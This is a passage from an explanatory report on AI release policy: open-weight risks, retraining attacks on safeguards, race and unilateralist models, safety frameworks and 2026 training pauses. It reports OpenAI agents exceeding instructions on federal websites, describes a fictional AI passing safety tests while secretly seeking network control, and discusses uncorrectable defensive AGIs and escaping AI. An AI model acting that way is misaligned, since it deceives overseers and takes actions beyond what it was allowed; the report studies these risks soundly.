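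While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model had practised on. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding work. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it wanted to avoid publishing a model that could hack better than any existing one, open or closed.

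Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The older K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). So the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Six weeks later, AISI found that the released version performed about as well as Mythos 5.

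A plausible explanation for the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is that much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon sits in specialised documents that a developer can find and remove, whereas writing an exploit mostly takes good programming and patience. A developer can't remove programming skill without ruining the product. Filtering is even less suited to preventing fraud, since a convincing fake email requires only fluent writing. It wouldn't help with misconfiguration either, because an agent that deletes a company's records by mistake uses only ordinary skills.

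Another approach is to make the weights resist retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model during training, each time adjusting the weights so that the attack would gain less. The models withstood as many as 5,000 steps of hostile training in their tests. Qi and colleagues retested the protection in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that modest changes to the attacker's settings could defeat it. A real attacker can try as many settings as they like, and the developer has no way to respond after release. For now this is a research idea, and a developer shouldn't rely on it for a dangerous model.

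A developer can also assume that every protection will fail, and ask how bad that would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested this before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised hacking challenges. The trained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "high" level of danger in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than the open models then available, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

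This test is more informative than checking whether a model refuses, and it suits any harm a developer can measure in advance. Its main weakness is that the result covers only the attacks known in 2025, while the weights will still be available when people have better training methods and better tools to connect to them.

Some developers also justify a release by comparing the model with others already available. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss went much beyond existing open models, and Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Even if these comparisons are correct every time, open models can still eventually reach any fixed capability, through a series of small steps or by following the best closed models at a distance. A developer that wants to keep a particular capability out of circulation needs an absolute limit, such as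 "no release if the model can do this task".

### What openness offers, and releasing in stages

These risks have to be weighed against the benefits of open weights. Some safety research requires the weights, and *Deep Ignorance* itself depended on researchers who could train and attack models freely. A firm that runs its own copy keeps its data private, and no provider can withdraw the model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which could not have happened with an open model running on their own machines.

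Open-weight models also benefit buyers by increasing competition. Aspen Digital reports that by July 2026 they handled most of the text that AI systems process in commercial use. Cloutier and colleagues write that recent open models can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed products, at a fraction of the price. But Aspen Digital also reports that six of the seven best open models were Chinese, which raises worries about censorship and espionage.

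Openness also helps defenders. Moonshot argues that owners of old software, which rarely gets a security review, could use an open model to look for flaws themselves. A programme restricted to selected partners will miss most of these owners. The argument is strongest where defenders can act on what the model finds, and weaker where a fix takes years or nobody maintains the software any more.

Developers can choose options between keeping a model fully closed and making it fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six degrees of access: fully closed, staged release, a hosted app, paid access for programmers, downloadable weights, and fully open. Under a tiered scheme, a developer could first offer a new model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only after outside testers had finished and defenders had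 had time to prepare.

Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights less than two weeks later, in early November. AISI's results came out more than a month after the weights did. A longer interval would give testers time to report while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights. The developer would also lose some customers, who could download a rival's model in the meantime.

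Weights shared with vetted researchers can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. A developer can reduce this risk by letting researchers examine and retrain the weights only on machines it controls, where they can't copy them. That would be enough for much of the research, but not for a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers.

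## Why the least careful actor can decide the outcome

When a capability spreads to many groups, some will be less careful with it than the groups that had it first. How much this matters depends largely on whether one group's mistake is enough to cause a disaster. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied versions of this problem. Much of their theory is simple enough to work through by hand, but nobody has measured the probabilities it uses, so comparisons between cases are more useful than any single result.

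### How small risks add up

Suppose n actors each have a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that they act independently. Each actor has a 1 − p chance of getting through the year without causing one. To find the chance that all of them do, multiply 1 − p by itself n times. Therefore

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 5% with five actors and 63% with a hundred, even though no individual actor is more dangerous. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once some of its members have the means to end it. If p is 1% a year, the median survival time is about 14 years with five actors and eight months with a hundred.

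Actors differ in how careful they are. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) allows for this by multiplying together the chances that each kind of actor causes no disaster. If 95 careful actors each have a 0.1% risk of causing a disaster and five careless ones each have a 20% risk, the chance of no disaster is 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one is about 70%.

| Change to the group | Chance of at least one disaster |
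|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The 95 careful actors become perfect | 67% |
| The five careless actors halve their risk | 46% |
| Four of the five careless actors stop | 27% |
| All five careless actors stop | 9% |

In the example, even perfect behaviour by 95% of the group reduces the total risk very little. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* suggests counting an actor with k times the risk as k actors, which makes each careless actor equivalent to about 200 careful ones. This limits what voluntary restraint can achieve, because the developers who volunteer are probably the ones who were already careful.

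The formula assumes that the actors are independent, but often they aren't. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, cites a warning that AI agents with some of the same components could share weaknesses. If a hundred firms run the same faulty model, they may all fail in the same week, or none may. For a given p, shared weaknesses make it less likely that anything goes wrong, but much worse if something does. Uncertainty about the danger has a similar effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or 2% for everyone. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among a hundred actors is 43% instead of 63%.

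Another reply is that only a few actors can do the worst harm, so only their restraint matters. An attack that needs thousands of copies of a model working at once takes a lot of computing power, which downloading the weights doesn't provide. But someone who only wants instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors needs very little computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case "easy nukes". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum summary of his paper, describes this as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want to devastate civilisation probably would, unless policing and global governance became much stronger. It's uncertain whether AI will make any weapon that easy to build.

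The formula also counts a single disaster as complete failure. That may suit an engineered pandemic, but most frauds and break-ins do limited damage, and defenders learn from them. If defenders could contain nine in ten incidents before they became disasters, and incidents caused by careless actors were no harder to contain than others, the 70% in the example would fall to about 10%. That is a far greater improvement than the careful actors could achieve by being more careful.

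### When everyone means well

A group can have the same problem without any careless members. Suppose 20 developers have each trained a model with the same new capability and must decide whether to publish the weights. They all want what is best for the world, but they can't be sure whether publishing would do more good than harm. If just one of them decides to publish, the capability becomes public, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

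In their model an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate of it is V plus a random error, and each actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Say that V is −1, so publishing is a bad idea, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer then publishes by mistake if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers publishes is

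1 − 0.841ᴺ

The chance that at least one developer is mistakenly optimistic enough to act is about 50% with four developers and 97% with 20. The developers are not biased as a group, since their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But an overly pessimistic developer changes nothing by holding back, while an overly optimistic one acts. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

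The 97% figure depends on the errors being independent. Developers who read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one of the 20 publishes falls to about 65%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single developer.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, though that is difficult if the evidence is itself dangerous. They can also vote. With five developers and V at −1, at least one publishes 58% of the time if each decides alone, but a majority favours publishing only 3% of the time. Actors who can't communicate can each require a higher estimate of V before publishing. Under one set of assumptions, the best threshold for a group of four is an estimate of 1 instead of 0. When V is −1, this cuts the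 chance that at least one of them publishes from 50% to about 9%. When V is +1, at least one still publishes 94% of the time.

These remedies have worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was less successful. Only four governments are thought to have known how it worked in the late 1970s, and all of them kept quiet, but the staff of the magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism and published it.

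The microbiologists could identify one another and shared a profession, which is less true of AI developers. Deferring to national law would help within each country. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it creates the same problem among countries, because the government that views a release most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Requiring unanimous consent creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken veto can block a good agreement.

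*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that the curse does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A rule of deferring to one's peers might have stopped him. They answer that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well more readily than failures, and that society may once have been so hostile to dissent that encouraging it was useful. The case for deference is stronger for model weights than for most decisions, because publishing them is irreversible.

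### What a race does to caution

Competition can also make actors less careful. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the burden itself, while most of the benefits go to society. Some companies' safety policies allow them to relax their precautions if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones.

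*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

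The simplest version has teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, at a cost of ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the cost, which gives

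s = μ / (en)

or full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because when teams differ widely in capability, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability and when everybody knows everyone's. With μ = 3 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

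| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in this example. When capabilities are public, a leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is worrying for AI because the leading developers are close together and their benchmark scores are public.

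But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. In the five-team race where nobody knows anyone's capability, halving e eliminates it.

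The race model leaves out a lot. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter suggests that teams may need some safety just to build an AI that works in the real world, and proposes adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator could change the result substantially, because if every team had to meet the same safety standard, the most capable team would still win and no team would lose its place by being careful. But a team outside the regulator's reach would gain an advantage over the others, which could tempt them to break the rule.

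In this model, the race also ends when one team wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That may be reasonable for a single decisive breakthrough. But with a fixed capability such as writing exploits, a second team gets it a few months after the first, and a fiftieth some years after that. A safe first team therefore removes only the first of many risks, unless it can use its lead to protect everyone from the teams that follow.

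### Whether careful developers could protect everyone else

One of the main reasons for hope is that leaders may stay ahead and have better AI for defence than careless groups have for attack. Byrnes (2022) is pessimistic about this in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes considers whether well-behaved AGIs could stop one that escapes human control because somebody built it carelessly.

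Byrnes argues that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to stop a bad one. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust even a good AGI enough to give it the powers it needs, and its resources may be limited. Sometimes the only adequate defence is to prevent anyone from building the bad AGI. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, which leaves drastic steps such as forcibly preventing everyone else from building AGI, or handing the defence to a friendly AGI that people could no longer correct or switch off.

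Careful developers have good reasons not to use an AGI aggressively against other people's projects. Doing so could be illegal or start a war, and a small mistake in the AGI's design could be catastrophic. The developers most likely to build a safe AGI may therefore be the least willing to use it this way. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* instead predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a "pivotal act", a decisive move to stop others, before the technology spreads, even if this is risky. One reason it gives is that people who run such projects tend to like power. If this prediction is right, the world might avoid having many careless actors but become subject to one very powerful group.

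Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers what different organisations could legally do with a defensive AI. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little else. The police generally have to wait for a crime and stay within their own territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a conflict. An attacker can break into data centres, steal money and ignore borders. But defenders can work openly with governments and have better access to staff, money and public trust.

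The same essay argues that if an attacker can take over by winning in a single domain, strong defences elsewhere don't help. But it also describes a fictional case in which several imperfect layers of defence are enough. An AI that manages logistics passes its safety tests while secretly pursuing control of the network. Outside monitoring detects its unusual traffic and use of computing power, and people disconnect it before it can consolidate its position.

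How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible. Byrnes has in mind AIs much more capable than a criminal with a stolen or downloaded model. Defenders can handle most lesser dangers without preventing every careless act, provided they notice it and have enough time and authority to respond. A pathogen that spreads before anyone detects it may leave them too little time.

### When one strong defender is enough

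The economist Jack Hirshleifer offers a way to tell these situations apart in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which describes two kinds of public good. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, while with a best-shot good, everyone gets as much as the largest contribution provides. Economists had usually assumed that the total supply of a public good was the sum of all contributions.

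Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city under siege. If the attackers can choose where to climb a wall, the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest section. If the city has several walls, one behind another, its safety depends only on the highest one.

In Varian's weakest-link case, nobody gains by making more effort than the person who makes the least, so the person with the least to gain from safety relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. Adding people makes the system less reliable if they differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds safety very expensive, but has no effect if they are identical. A dangerous capability therefore becomes harder to contain mainly because the newcomers are more varied, rather than more numerous. Varian also finds that making people pay for any failure is not enough, in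 general, to fix weakest-link problems. A court has to set a standard of care and penalise those who fall below it.

An asteroid heading for Earth is a best-shot problem. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that a single country would have enough reason to deflect it alone. With best-shot goods, everyone may wait for somebody else to pay, and Hirshleifer finds that this makes undersupply worse than it is for ordinary public goods. This seems unlikely to matter for an asteroid because the stakes are so high.

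Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, because one published copy makes it available to everyone. Finding and patching a flaw in widely used software is closer to a best-shot problem, because one capable company can do it for the whole world. But each organisation has to install the patch itself, and an attacker can look for the ones that haven't. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study this kind of contest, in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their best.

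Defenders can sometimes make their safety depend less on the least careful actor. If a cloud company installs a patch on all its customers' machines automatically, protection no longer depends on each customer installing it. Dividing a network into sealed-off parts also helps, because a break-in at the weakest firm then stays there. This is harder to do with vaccines. One laboratory can design a vaccine for everyone, but factories still have to make enough doses, and people have to take them in time.

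## What AI companies have promised and how far they have kept to it

Several of the largest AI developers have written safety frameworks, which set out in advance when they would hold a model back. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Most of the promises require the company to have certain protections in place before it releases a model with a certain dangerous capability or, in some cases, trains it further.

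### How a safety framework works

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls the basic idea an if-then commitment. Its example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company first defines a "tripwire", the level of ability that triggers a response. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

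The company may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the released version. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, which rules out publishing them. A company that can't meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, it would have to pause development once tests suggested the tripwire was near.

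Testing for the tripwire is the hard part, because a company can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. It could instead give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%, it would have to watch 29 novices try and all of them fail, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. For a threshold of 1%, all of 299 novices would have to fail.

Companies therefore rely mostly on cheaper tests that are easier than the real task, such as biology exam questions. A model that does badly on these is probably not dangerous, although it may have scored low because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the answers, and knowing them is only part of making a weapon. Some companies allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model comes near a threshold instead of waiting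 until it has clearly crossed it.

The Carnegie primer accepts that the method works less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents. Most fraud does harm in this way, as do most accidents caused by misconfiguration.

### From one framework to twelve

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in 2025. Four more joined later. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below their own thresholds.

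METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks published by December 2025. At least eight of the 20 companies had therefore missed the deadline by most of a year. The twelve frameworks also differ in what they promise.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Security for weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
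| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal once a capability spreads. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a dangerous model still counts as dangerous after other companies have released similar ones. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta's arguably doesn't uniquely enable the attack, so the threshold becomes harder to reach as other companies release models.

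The Carnegie primer predicted that companies would try out these rules voluntarily so that governments could later turn the workable ones into law. This has begun to happen in California, which now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Exceptions and retreats

A company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival that carries on. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an "escape clause" for early commitments. Under its sample wording, a company "may cease adhering to these commitments" when a developer that ignores them is close to building more capable models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a broader exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm beforehand that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment,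 and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The sample clause covers only rivals that are about to take the lead, of which there will never be many, whereas OpenAI's exception covers the growing number that reach a fixed level of danger. If each rival able to build a system that dangerous has a 10% chance of releasing it without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three rivals and 96% with 30. With that many rivals, an exception meant for emergencies would apply almost all the time. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, may already trigger it.

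The early frameworks also contained firmer promises to pause than the current ones. In 2024 Anthropic promised to pause release and development as needed to keep its commitments, and OpenAI said it would not further develop any model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. Google DeepMind made a looser promise to put work on hold "or implement additional protocols". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) finds that these three companies and Meta have since "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse its change, which it made in version 3.0 of its policy.

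At about the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development under some conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

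There is a reasonable defence of the retreat. If a company would not stop while its rivals raced ahead, it is more honest to say so, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a careful team gives up a lot when a rival is close behind. But if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. And a company that rewrites a promise just as it starts to constrain the company gives everyone else reason to trust its next promise less.

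### What outsiders can check

Before most of the frameworks existed, the White House obtained eight voluntary promises from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple the following year. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not undo these promises.

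*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the eight promises. A company got one point for each indicator if it had published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024 that it had met it. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

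The average score for securing model weights was only 17%. This promise had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points, and eleven of them earned none.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still protect their weights. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, while others mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to guard. The method can also overstate security, because a company can get the point for describing an insider-threat programme that barely works. Wang and colleagues measured how much an outsider can verify, which for weight security was very little at the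 end of 2024. They recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and include a way for the public to check them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on judgement. For its summer 2026 index it gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, using published documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where a perfect A is worth 4.0.

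| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework, and the index recommends that Mistral, the French developer, publish a full one. xAI has a framework, but the index finds no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so crossing one doesn't commit the company to any action. The better-graded companies have gaps too. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and it's unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' agreement.

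The exact scores deserve some caution because the experts chose their own weights and some of the 37 indicators don't measure whether a company kept a promise, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The evidence also predates most of the pauses in 2026, which might have raised some of the scores. Even without the grades, the evidence shows which developers have published rules for themselves and which haven't.

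### What the pauses of 2026 delayed

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed an incident, although frameworks are meant to produce restraint earlier, when a test result is worrying. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI's second halt in three months. On 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Within hours OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards, and it said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

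Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, was closer to the original idea. The company decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it put off pretraining to work on both. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

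The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate for the six-week delay is two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the pause holds up only one training run. Researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime, with help from the models they already have, and can use what they find when the run begins.

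The waiting period does more, because it slows the process in which each model helps build the next. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives separate estimates for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
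| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
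| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland's figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and those for the waiting periods assume that a company keeps waiting the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Even so, his figures are far from the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

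The pause can also be valued for the security it adds, not only for the days of delay. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to protect its weights, and a theft would give others the model's capabilities with no lag. If the extra security prevents one theft, it could keep a dangerous capability out of other hands for months.

Outsiders can't easily tell how real Anthropic's pause is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as its staff, so they would be better able to judge.

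### A shared limit for leading developers

An agreement among several companies might achieve more than a pause by one. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the proposal's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

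The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of p₁ the first time, p₂ the second time, and so on up to p_N. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, and two companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text.

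The compute thresholds that governments use get weaker every year as methods improve. Perplexity has an advantage over them because it measures a result of training, so it reflects better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures as a first step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

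Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Loss is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since they could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the remaining compute into practice tasks.

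These objections seem especially strong for misuse. Moonshot traced some of K3.1 Pro's skill at exploiting software to security tasks it had practised on, and loss measured before that practice would not reveal the skill gained from it. A usable limit would probably need to combine loss with tests of the finished model for specific dangerous skills.

The proposal has larger gaps than the choice of yardstick. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a "fancy" way of saying "there are no limits".

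### How far voluntary promises reach

One advantage of voluntary restraint is that a company can act in days, while a legislature may take years. The company also knows things about its models that officials don't. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an example of such restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

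The growth from one framework to twelve in just over two years fits this account, and so does Anthropic's quick reply to OpenAI's figures. But companies can also copy one another's retreats, and four of them weakened their promises to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also races to build more capable AI, because it has more influence when it leads, and that this pushes its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence is not worth the faster race if the industry's best safety practices are still inadequate.

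The most serious limitation of these commitments is that they don't cover every developer or user. The Carnegie primer, written to promote them, warns that capabilities will get cheaper and bring in more players, making it less likely that everyone will follow the same practices. The four developers in the index without a full framework, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, all publish the weights of capable models. Moonshot was not among METR's twelve either. It did remove security material from K3.1 Pro's training data, so a developer can show some restraint without a framework, but nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what it would do or held it to a standard. Criminal groups and careless businesses make no such commitments, and a framework affects them only while the model they want is available solely through the service of a company that has one.

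If only one leading developer keeps a promise to wait, it may not even delay the developers behind it. They learn from any strong model they can access, so when Anthropic waits, they can study or distill OpenAI's. If all the leading developers waited, the others would have less to copy, and a capability would probably reach the public later.

Many people inside the companies now hold a similar view. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down at once. Amodei now wants a federal law that would apply to American developers whether or not they had volunteered. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training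 or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

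## What holding back Claude Mythos Preview achieved in 2026

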